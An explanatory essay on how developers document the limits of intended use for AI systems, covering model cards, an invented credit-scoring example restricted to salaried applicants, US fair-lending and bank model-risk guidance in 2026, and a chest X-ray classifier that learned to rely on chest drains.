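# Stating the limits of intended use for AI systems

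## What a statement of limits contains

A statement of limits is the part of an AI system's documentation where the developer, the organisation that builds the system, explains where the system works less well and where nobody should use it. It may appear in the instructions for a medical device, the usage policy of an online service, or a model card, a short document published with a model. Its most important reader is usually the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, often in a setting unfamiliar to the developer and on people the system was never tested on.

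Writers use the basic terms loosely, so this paragraph defines them with one example. A system's intended use is the task, users, people affected and conditions for which the developer built and tested it (EU law has its own term, "intended purpose"). For example, a company might build a phone app that names garden plants from photographs, for hobby gardeners in the Pacific Northwest. A limitation is a known condition, inside or near the intended use, under which the system performs worse and users need to take more care. The app might name seedlings less reliably than grown plants. An out-of-scope use is one the developer says the system is not meant for and users should avoid, such as checking whether a wild berry is safe to eat.

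An edge case is a rare or extreme input or situation at or near the limits of what the developer built the system to handle, such as a rose leaf under thick frost. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a gardener moves to New Zealand and uses the app there, even with the same settings.

Of these terms, "edge case" has the least settled definition. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no single definition even within their own field. They adopt one that counts a rare situation as an edge case if it will occur often enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem. Similarly, a one-in-a-million photograph hardly matters to an app with a thousand users, but it turns up daily in an app that receives a few million pictures a day. They also describe a proposal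 to separate edge cases, where one parameter is extreme (such as very poor visibility), from corner cases, where several ordinary conditions coincide (such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking). Much of the literature ignores this distinction, but it matters for documentation because a developer who lists conditions one at a time will miss the combinations.

### Why a good average can hide a failure

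Developers tend to summarise a test in one average, which weights the model's accuracy on each group by that group's share of the test data. Suppose a model is 97% accurate on a majority that makes up 95% of the data, and 50% accurate on the remaining 5%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question with balanced answers. The average still looks fine, at 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 50, or about 94.7%. If the same model is used in a town where the smaller group makes up 30% of the people, the average drops to 82.9%. A group missing from the test data has no weight, so the model could fail on every one of its members without changing the average.

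Measured gaps can be larger than that. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. A standard classifier for toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on its worst demographic subgroup, meaning a part of the test data that shares a feature and is scored separately. A training method that concentrates on the worst subgroup raised that 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the classifier's average. A tumour detector for tissue slides was 93.2% accurate at the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate at a hospital outside it.

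Those models are old, but the problem remains. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training methods, starts from the same observation, that average accuracy on the training data hides failures on rare groups. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that gaps between demographic groups persist in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's face recognition tests.

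The newest general-purpose models have a related gap between how often they answer correctly on one try and how consistently they do so over many. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on short questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting all sixteen answers right, on four tries at each of four close variants of a question, was 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so the figures overstate how often these models fail easy questions in general. Still, a deployer who plans to run the same task thousands of times learns more from the sixteen-answer figure than from the single-try figure, and a developer can name reading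 images as a condition in its statement of limits.

Some groups are missing from the data for reasons that are hard to spot in the data itself. For example, a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that in such cases, a shift that looks mild among the recorded cases may hide a serious loss of performance in groups whose outcomes nobody recorded.

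A model can also perform poorly on a subgroup that is well represented in its training data. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on New York police stops to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon, it did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training on those groups alone did not help. The researchers suspected that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. A developer in that position cannot promise that more data will close the gap, and has to report the gap as a limitation.

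### Four reasons for excluding a use

Developers exclude uses for different reasons, and their documents often run the reasons together.

A statement of limits may exclude a use because nobody has tested it. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text, restricts use to English because the company had not purposely trained or evaluated the model in any other language. CLIP might work well in Portuguese, and a deployer could build a test to find out. OpenAI also advises against using CLIP for image search in a constrained setting unless someone first tests the model thoroughly with the exact, fixed set of categories the search will use.

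In other cases the developer did run the test and the model failed. OpenAI lists fine-grained classification and counting objects as limitations of CLIP, but gives no figures and leaves readers to infer that CLIP is a poor choice for counting stock in a warehouse. That use needs a changed model and then a new test, because the same model would fail again.

A model may also perform decently and still be unsuitable because an error would do too much harm. Expected harm is roughly the error rate times the harm from one error. A 3% error rate is a mild nuisance in an app that names roses, but it can poison people who use an app to identify wild berries. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), the card for a multilingual language model from an open research collaboration, excludes high-stakes settings for this reason, including scoring people for employment, education or credit. Better accuracy helps,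 but the accuracy needed depends on how harmful an error would be. A human check that reliably catches errors may reduce harm as much as retraining the model.

Finally, a statement may exclude a use because it is unlawful or unethical. BigScience lists such uses separately under the heading of misuse, including harassment, disinformation and surveillance without consent. Better performance does not make these uses acceptable, and a more accurate tool for watching people without their consent may be worse. Only a change in the law, or in the moral judgment behind the exclusion, could justify removing it.

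The deployer's next step depends on the reason for the exclusion. For example, a children's hospital might want to use a diagnostic model whose documentation reads "not for patients under 18". The same wording could be used for several different reasons. If the developer had no children in its test data, the hospital can run a study. If the developer tested the model on children and accuracy fell sharply, the same study would waste time and might put patients at risk. If accuracy was respectable but a missed case could kill, the hospital needs to work out what check would catch the miss. If the law forbids the use, a study would not make it permissible.

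A use can be excluded for several reasons at once, and resolving one doesn't resolve the others. OpenAI's card leaves unclear whether it excludes surveillance and facial recognition on ethical grounds or only until safeguards exist. The company calls both "always out-of-scope regardless of performance", which reads like an ethical exclusion. But it explains that such uses may be premature "currently", given the lack of testing norms and of checks on fair use. On that explanation, the exclusion could lapse once those norms and checks exist, so "always" is too strong.

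The reason for a limit also matters after something goes wrong. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a "Scope" field to the model card for known problems that the producer cannot or will not fix. Its sample entry declares that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections (inputs that insert their own instructions) are out of scope. Under the proposed reporting process, the model's maker would probably close a report about an out-of-scope problem as invalid. This spares developers pointless reports, but it also gives them a motive to declare many problems out of scope. An exclusion is much easier to contest when the reason for it is stated.

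### The model card and its two samples

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the common template for these statements in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). It is a record of one or two pages with nine sections, from basic details of the model to caveats. Their main concern was that average results can hide poor performance for some groups. They gave the example of car safety, where test engineers introduced crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They therefore asked developers to report results separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

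"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes an out-of-scope field, which should cover technology that people might confuse with the model and related contexts where they might try to use it. The field is based on warning labels on food and toys, and on disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and refers users with colour images to a related model.

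Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the template works. One covers a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained on photographs of celebrities. The other covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, an online comment-scoring service from Google's unit Jigsaw. The entries that bear on limits are these:

| Field | What the developer enters | Smile detector | Toxicity classifier |
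|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | The tasks the developer had in mind, broad or narrow | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling pictures | Support for human moderators, feedback to people writing comments |
| Intended users | Hobbyists, businesses or others | "Particularly" younger audiences | No separate entry |
| Out-of-scope uses | Lookalike technology and tempting contexts | Emotion detection | Fully automated moderation; judgments about specific individuals |
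| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may change performance | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity relevant but untested | Terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
| Caveats | Remaining gaps and advice | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes | Artificial test comments that cover a small set of cases |

The entry on emotion detection is the best of the exclusions because it includes a reason. The people who labelled the photographs recorded whether each face appeared to be smiling, not how the person felt. The developers therefore could not have tested emotion detection on this data, and even a very high score for detecting smiles would not be evidence that the system can detect emotions.

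The smile card is weaker on what the tests did find. When the model labeled older men as smiling, it was wrong unusually often. It also missed a larger share of men's real smiles than women's. In the body of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to use the model on a diverse audience, and that it suits tasks where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence. The card's caveats include neither conclusion, so someone with only the card would have to infer both from the charts.

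The toxicity card lists exclusions without reasons, though its test results suggest one. The tests use a variant of AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Version 1 of the classifier scored low on this measure for comments containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". A fully automatic filter built on it would have made many of its mistakes on those comments. Version 5's scores were more even, after Jigsaw had worked on the problem. A limit of this kind applies to a specific version, and Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API stays active only until 31 December 2026, after which this card will no longer describe a system in service.

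In the factors field, developers list the factors that probably matter separately from the factors they tested, and explain any difference. This separation deserves more use than it gets, because it shows which conditions were not tested. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has the template's entries for intended uses, users and out-of-scope uses, but it puts potential misuse under "out-of-scope", which blurs BigScience's distinction between unsuitable uses and wrong ones. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found intended uses in almost all the cards it examined, but limitations or inappropriate uses in fewer.

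### From a vague warning to a usable one

"May be inaccurate in some cases" is true of every system anyone has built, and for that reason it helps nobody decide anything. BigScience's card does only slightly better with its warning that BLOOM may "make errors, including producing incorrect information as if it were factual". The reader learns what an error looks like, but not when to expect one or how often. Compare a warning for the tumour detector, written around the figures from Koh and colleagues:

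> We expect the model to be less accurate on slides from hospitals outside the training data. Its accuracy was 93% at the training hospitals and 70% at the one outside hospital we tested. A pathologist should read every slide until you have tested the model on your own slides.

The difference lies in four elements, which form a checklist for comparing developers' wording in the cases that follow. Mitchell and colleagues have no such list.

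1. The condition, in terms the user can recognise before relying on the output.
2. The size of the performance drop, with the normal figure beside it.
3. The evidence: who tested what, on how much data, and how firm the result is.
4. What to do instead, whether that is another model, a human check or a local test.

Even the tumour warning could give better evidence. When Koh and colleagues repeated the training, accuracy at the new hospital varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so "70%" is less exact than it looks. They also caution that this type of comparison can mix the effect of the shift with the effect of one hospital's slides being harder to classify. Results from one outside hospital are also weak evidence of what will happen at a second.

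The sample wordings in Mitchell and colleagues' "Model Cards for Model Reporting" are incomplete as statements of limits. The 100-token rule contains only a condition, and the black-and-white rule contains a condition and an alternative, but neither includes a performance figure. The paper offers both as illustrations of one field, and a full card would have its figures elsewhere. But users often read the warning and skip the charts, so the relevant figure is worth repeating beside the warning.

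The second element also depends on why the developer excluded the use. If nobody has tested the use, there is no drop to report, and the developer should write "unknown". If the law forbids the use, the size of the drop does not matter, and the developer should cite the legal provision as evidence. If the concern is the harm an error could cause, the developer should give the error rate even if it is low, because the deployer needs it to weigh that harm.

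People stop reading when a list of warnings gets too long, even if each warning is precise. A developer who knows of forty conditions in which the system performs poorly therefore has to choose which to feature. It makes sense to rank them by expected harm within the intended use and put the lower-ranked ones in an appendix. A precise statement can also be dishonest. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommend outside audits alongside it. The four elements do make a claim checkable. A deployer with a few hundred local slides can test whether the 70% figure is about right, which would be impossible if the statement had given only "some cases".

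## A credit model restricted to salaried applicants

Banks seldom publish the documentation for their credit models, so this section's example and its figures are invented. A lender offers personal loans of $10,000. It uses a model to predict how likely each applicant is to default, or fail to repay, and approves loans that look profitable at the predicted risk. After a few years, the lender's analysts use 100,000 past loans to check the model's calibration, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match the observed default rates.

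### A loss hidden in a good average

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 96,000 | 3,840 (4.0%) | 3,936 (4.1%) |
| Self-employed | 4,000 | 200 (5.0%) | 360 (9.0%) |
| All | 100,000 | 4,040 (4.04%) | 4,296 (4.30%) |

Self-employed borrowers took 4% of the loans but account for 160 of the 256 defaults beyond the model's prediction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would usually move the observed rate in a group of 4,000 loans by less than one percentage point. An analyst who read only the bottom row would find the model off by about a quarter of a percentage point, and would probably leave it alone.

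Whether a gap of four points matters depends on the lender's costs. Suppose a loan that the borrower repays earns 5% of its value, and a default loses 60%. If a share p of borrowers default, the average return, as a percentage of the loan, is

5 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 5 − 65p

The expected profit per loan is zero when p = 5/65, or about 7.7%, and above that rate the lender loses money. At the predicted rate of 5.0%, a loan to a self-employed borrower should earn $175 on average. At the observed rate of 9.0%, it loses $85. The lender expected a profit of $700,000 from these 4,000 loans but lost $340,000. It could easily miss this loss in its accounts, because the salaried borrowers brought in about $22.4 million.

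The error for the self-employed is costly because the predicted default rate is below the break-even rate of 7.7% and the observed rate is above it. An error of the same size could be harmless for another group. If the model had predicted 1% and 5% had defaulted, the lender would have approved the same loans and still made money on them. The break-even rate depends on the price of the loan. If the lender charged enough to earn 6% on a repaid loan, the rate would rise to 9.1% and the loans to the self-employed would roughly pay for themselves, provided the higher charge did not push more borrowers into default.

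### Why the model fails on the self-employed

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error. The data has 24 salaried borrowers for every self-employed one, so that total depends almost entirely on the salaried. Suppose a recent jump in income is a good sign among employees, who may have won a promotion, and a poor sign among the self-employed, who may have had one lucky contract. The model will learn the employees' pattern and apply it to everyone. More loans to self-employed borrowers in the training data would help.

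More examples of self-employed borrowers would help less with the income figure. An employee on $60,000 receives about the same sum every month. A self-employed carpenter might take in $110,000, spend $50,000 on timber, insurance and a van, and report a profit of $60,000. The model receives the same number for both, although one client who pays late can cost the carpenter a month's income. With more examples, the model could learn that self-employed borrowers are riskier on average, but it still could not distinguish a carpenter with twenty regular clients from one with a single client, because the application form doesn't record the difference. The lender needs new fields for that, such as the profit in each of the last two years.

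Government loan programmes have long asked such borrowers for different evidence. The Federal Register (1994) describes a proposal by the US Department of Veterans Affairs to require income tax returns from some applicants for the home loans it guarantees. These applicants included the self-employed and people who worked on commission, in the building trades or in seasonal jobs. Many in the last three groups are employees, so a lender worried about irregular income may find "self-employed" too narrow a label.

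The lender also knows the outcomes only for applicants it approved. If its loan officers used to approve only self-employed people with excellent accounts, the 9.0% describes the best of them, and the others might have defaulted more often. If the officers were prejudiced against small traders, the people they turned away might have defaulted less often. The lender can find out only by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. At an average loss of $85 per loan, a trial of 500 loans would cost about $42,500, and more if the refused applicants were riskier.

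Until the lender has better inputs, it makes more sense to stop using the model for self-employed applicants than to rescale its predictions. Multiplying each self-employed applicant's predicted risk by 1.8, the ratio of 9.0 to 5.0, would correct the average, and the lender would then approve any self-employed applicant with an original prediction below about 4.3%. But this works only if the model ranks self-employed applicants correctly among themselves. If it cannot distinguish between the two carpenters, the lender will refuse some applicants like the safer one and approve some like the riskier one.

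### Wording the restriction

The shortest version would be "for salaried applicants only", which gives a condition and nothing else. A fuller draft adds the size of the error, the evidence and the alternative:

> This model is intended only for salaried applicants. It predicted that 5.0% of self-employed borrowers would default, but 9.0% did, and we lose money when the default rate is above 7.7%. For salaried borrowers, it predicted 4.0% and 4.1% defaulted. These figures come from 100,000 approved loans, 4,000 of them to self-employed borrowers. Self-employed applicants should be referred to an underwriter, who should review two years of business accounts.

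The weak word in the draft is "salaried", which covers a nurse who started a hospital job three weeks ago and has one payslip. The lender can check whether applicants like her should be included by using its own records to compare predicted and observed defaults among borrowers who were in the first months of a job. A recent job change is not necessarily a warning sign. Mortgage rules from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2021), since superseded, allowed lenders to count income as stable despite frequent job changes if the applicant stayed in one line of work and kept advancing.

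A teacher earns $50,000 from a school and $15,000 from private tutoring. Rather than exclude her from the model because of the tutoring, the lender could score her on the school salary alone. If that salary is enough for approval, the tutoring income makes no difference; otherwise, an underwriter can consider it. This approach is less safe for a teacher who runs a restaurant at a loss, because she is using her salary to pay the restaurant's debts, so the lender has to ask about such debts on the application form.

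Gig workers are harder to classify because their payments look like wages. A courier who is paid by a delivery app every Friday may have a bank statement that resembles an employee's, but he still has to pay for fuel and repairs, so his income has the same problem as the carpenter's. He may not think of himself as self-employed either. In the US, the tax form settles most such cases, since employees receive a W-2 and contractors usually receive a 1099. A clause that refers to the form is easier to apply than one that uses the term "self-employed". But it could still admit a woman who owns a small company and pays herself a salary. Her payslips are genuine, even though her income depends on the business as much as the carpenter's does.

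An engineer on parental leave has a permanent job and four months of low payslips. If the model uses those payslips, it will treat her as poorly paid. If the intended-use clause excludes people on leave, the lender gets close to breaking Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation forbids lenders to assume, or to infer from aggregate statistics, that any category of people will have children and lose income as a result. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* still allows a lender to consider the amount and probable continuance of an applicant's income. The sensible course is to ask her employer when she will return and at what salary, and to enter both in the model.

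A cook whose restaurant pays him in cash every week is an employee with a steady wage, and his only difficulty is proving it. The sample refusal notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* list "Unable to verify income" separately from "Temporary or irregular employment", and the clause should separate them too. A tax return or a letter from the restaurant might solve the cook's problem, but neither would solve the courier's.

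A revised clause could read:

> This model is only for applicants who earn a wage or salary, full-time or part-time, from an employer in which they own less than a quarter. It takes only income that appears on payslips or an employer's tax form or, for an applicant on leave, the salary that the employer confirms for their return. If the applicant also runs a business, an underwriter assesses the application when the score on the wage alone is too low, or when the business has debts or lost money last year. Underwriters also assess everyone else, including employees whose wage you cannot verify. Among 4,000 self-employed borrowers, the model predicted that 5.0% would default, but 9.0% did, and we lose money above 7.7%. Among 96,000 salaried borrowers, it predicted 4.0% and 4.1% defaulted. All these borrowers were approved applicants. We have not tested the model on pensioners or people who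 live on benefits.

The ownership limit of a quarter is a guess. The lender should compare repayment by borrowers above and below it, and change the limit if there appears to be a better one.

### From a clause to an eligibility check

The revised clause is about three times as long as a busy loan officer will read. Most of it can go into the lender's software instead, as an eligibility check that runs before the model does. This is a form of technical enforcement, meaning a built-in check that stops or restricts the system outside its stated limits. It could work like this:

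1. The application form asks where each part of the applicant's income comes from, and whether the applicant owns any of the employer. It doesn't ask people to choose between "employed" and "self-employed", because couriers and company owners may choose wrongly in good faith.
2. The software applies the clause to the answers. If an answer is missing, it asks again and does not assume that the applicant qualifies.
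3. The model scores eligible applicants. Everyone else goes to an underwriter, with the reason for the referral and without a score. An underwriter who finds "5% risk" at the top of a file will struggle to ignore it.
4. The lender stores the hidden scores of referred applicants, so that analysts can test later versions of the model on them.
5. Staff may override the check if they record a reason, and a manager reads those reasons every month.

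People will learn how the check works. If brokers find out that applicants with payslips get an answer in minutes while those with business accounts wait a fortnight, some self-employed applicants will present themselves as employees of a relative's business. A sudden fall in the share of applications referred, say from 4% to 1% with no change in the lender's advertising, is worth investigating.

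The check will also make mistakes, and wrongly referring salaried applicants can cost the lender more than missing self-employed ones. Suppose an underwriter's review costs $50. If the check lets through one in ten of the 4,000 self-employed applicants, the lender loses about $34,000 on those 400 loans. If it wrongly refers one in a hundred of the 96,000 salaried applicants, the lender spends $48,000 on 960 needless reviews. The lender therefore has to test the check as carefully on salaried applicants as on self-employed ones.

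### Shutting people out of credit

Of the 4,000 self-employed borrowers in the example, 3,640 repaid. A lender that refused the whole group would turn away about ten good borrowers for every bad one. It would also stop collecting the records it needs to build a better model, so the exclusion could last indefinitely. Credit models already miss many people for lack of data. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post, cites a 2015 estimate that 26 million American adults had no record at the nationwide credit bureaus, and that another 19 million had too little on file for a widely used scoring model. The post expressed hope that AI could use additional information to assess some of them, but restricting a model by employment type appears to work against that aim.

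Part of the reply is that bad loans hurt borrowers too. The model's error led 160 more self-employed people into default than the lender expected, and a default can affect someone for years. This is a fair point about the 360 who defaulted, but it doesn't help the 3,640 who repaid. A better reply is that the clause restricts only the model, so an underwriter can still approve a self-employed applicant.

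That depends on whether the second assessment pays for itself. Suppose an underwriter with two years of accounts could sort the 4,000 borrowers into 2,500 with steady profits, of whom 6% default, and 1,500 without, of whom 14% default. The total is still 360 defaults. Lending only to the steady group earns $110 per loan, or $275,000 in all. At $50 per review, the lender spends $200,000 on underwriters and keeps $75,000. If a review costs more than about $69, the lender would lose less by refusing everyone, and a lender under pressure might do so in practice by leaving referrals in a queue.

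So the objection holds against some lenders but not others, and outsiders could tell which by looking at how long referred applicants wait and how many of them get a loan. The case for a proper review is much stronger for larger loans, because the profit grows with the loan while the cost of reading the accounts stays about the same.

### Fair-lending law in 2026

US law does not protect the self-employed as a group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the exercise of certain consumer rights. The CFPB's sample notices list "Type of occupation" among the possible reasons for a low credit score. A lender therefore does not discriminate on a prohibited ground merely by not using its model for self-employed applicants.

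The phrase "salaried applicants only" is riskier because it excludes more people than the self-employed. Under Regulation B, a lender may not discount or exclude income because it comes from part-time work or a pension. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* requires lenders to judge such income, along with alimony, child support and public assistance, by the applicant's actual circumstances and not by statistics about a group. The lender can use the table of defaults above to justify its restriction on the self-employed, but even if the table had shown the same gap for pensioners, the lender could not have used it to discount their pensions. An individual review by an underwriter fits the rule better. However, Regulation B covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so a review that took weeks longer for pensioners might also create legal problems.

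A neutral rule can also disproportionately affect a protected group. If 4% of the lender's applicants were self-employed, but 12% of those born in one country were, the eligibility check would refer that group at three times the overall rate. From 1977 until this year, Regulation B contained an "effects test" for such cases, better known as disparate impact. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the test as barring practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, whatever the lender intended.

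The CFPB removed the test in a rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The agency now holds, in its own summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A lender still breaks the rules if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic. Anyone challenging the eligibility check under the new rule would have to show that intention.

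The change may matter less in this example than it seems. The lender loses money on self-employed applicants, which gives it a strong business reason to keep them away from the model, so the restriction would probably have survived the old test. A flat refusal to lend to them would have been harder to defend, because accounts can identify 2,500 profitable borrowers. The old test gave lenders a reason to look for milder alternatives, such as reviewing accounts, and the new federal rule mostly does not.

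However, lenders would be unwise to rely on the change. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the agency's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs alongside the Legal Defense Fund, argues in its legal library that the rule defies 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

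Enforcement now depends heavily on where the lender does business. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. California's legislature has since passed a bill to step up enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). A lender that works in several states will want to know how many people in each protected group its check refers, and whether a narrower rule would serve the same purpose.

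If the lender refuses an applicant, it must give the actual main reasons. The CFPB's appendix warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on the sample form if they refused the applicant for a different one. For example, a lender that turned someone down for being self-employed could not give "income insufficient" as the reason. It would not have to explain why self-employment counted against the applicant.

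The same duty applies when a complex model makes the decision. The CFPB said so in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, which PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists among the documents the agency withdrew in May 2025. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. Either way, the duty remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted.

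### What US bank supervisors advise

Bank supervisors worry instead that the same model will lose the bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. It listed two main sources of model risk, which were fundamental errors in a model and incorrect or inappropriate use of a sound one. The lender in the example has the second problem if it built its model for employees and then used it to assess self-employed carpenters. The guidance also asked for "a clear statement of purpose" at the start of development, so that developers would build the model in line with its intended use.

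The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It comes from the same two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It keeps both ideas, that effective use "depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations" and that even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it. A bank that wants to extend a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and review its existing controls. In the example, the analysis would be the table of defaults by employment type, and the eligibility check would be one of the controls.

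The agencies also suggest limiting a model's use or monitoring it more closely if an urgent business need forces a bank to use it before validating it. They expect a bank to validate models it buys, even when the vendor withholds the code or the data. A lender that buys such a model might never learn how few self-employed borrowers were in the vendor's training data, but it could still compare predictions with outcomes on its own loans, which is all the analysts in the example did.

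The agencies state in SR 26-2 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, and SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring to replace it. EU law, by contrast, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, with binding duties.

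The definition of a "model" in SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The eligibility check might fall outside the guidance because it is a list of if-then rules. But the lender chose those rules by studying default statistics, so one could also argue that the check is a model. A careful bank would test the check together with the credit model, since a mistake in the rules could let the model score applicants who aren't salaried.

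Generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, are also outside SR 26-2. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave the choice of controls to each bank's risk management. This exclusion matters for the second assessment in the example because the lender's cheapest way to bring the cost of a review below $69 might well be an AI agent that reads business accounts and drafts a recommendation for the underwriter.

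The OCC addressed such systems on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the current US administration's term for AI. It is a framework for bank examiners and covers credit decisions among other uses. Its first component, "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", is close to a statement of limits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document the following before deployment and after any material change:

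- what the system is designed to do, and what it is not designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may access, and which actions it could take
- when a person may need to review its work or suspend it

The entry for the agent that reads accounts might permit it to summarise two years of accounts and ask the applicant for missing pages, but forbid it to approve or refuse anyone. Underwriters and the eligibility check could start it. It could open only the documents in the current application. A person would take over if the accounts showed a loss or the agent could not reconcile them with the bank statements. A model card from 2018 has no obvious place for most of this, because a model that only produces a score takes no actions. But the component as Morrison Foerster summarise it has no entry for how much worse the system performs outside its purpose. Testing is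 a separate component, so a bank that filled in only this one would have a list of boundaries without performance figures.

The word "may" in that list is deliberate. The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Morrison Foerster still advise banks that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. One such consideration is that risk depends more on consequences than on technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By that reasoning, the lender should scrutinize the agent's permission to contact applicants, and any later permission to decide, more than its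 skill at reading accounts.

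## Edge-case testing, with an X-ray classifier as the example

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a classifier that detected collapsed lungs well on average, but much less well in the patients who most needed a diagnosis (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2020). A lung collapses when air gets between it and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Diagnosis matters most for patients who don't yet have a drain, because an untreated collapse can kill.

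The classifier was a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The collection had labels for 14 diseases but none for drains. On the test images, the network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with earlier published results. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without drains. To check this, the team labelled every test image as "drain" or "no drain" and scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. At a threshold where the network gave false alarms on half of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, it found 99% of collapsed lungs in patients with drains and 85% in patients without them.

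The cause was in the data. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, because hospitals take many X-rays of patients they are already treating. A drain is also much easier to see than the faint edge of a slightly collapsed lung, which radiologists often miss. Training reinforces any cue that reduces errors, so the network learned to rely on the drain. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

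The documentation for this classifier should have carried a sentence like this:

> This model is not reliable for finding untreated collapsed lungs. In a test set where 80% of collapsed lungs had a chest drain, its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for patients without one. A radiologist should therefore read every X-ray that shows no drain.

Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pre-trained image models on the smallest quarter of lung collapses in another collection. They first trained a simple classifier on each model's output, leaving the model itself unchanged. One classifier, with an overall AUC of 0.958, found 97% of the small collapses in patients with drains. In patients without drains, all eight classifiers did no better than guessing. After the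 whole model behind the 0.958 classifier was retrained, it found 72% of the small collapses in patients without drains.

### Looking for weak spots

A lender can identify self-employed borrowers from the application form, but the X-ray collection had no field for drains, so a tester needs several ways to find the X-rays that show them.

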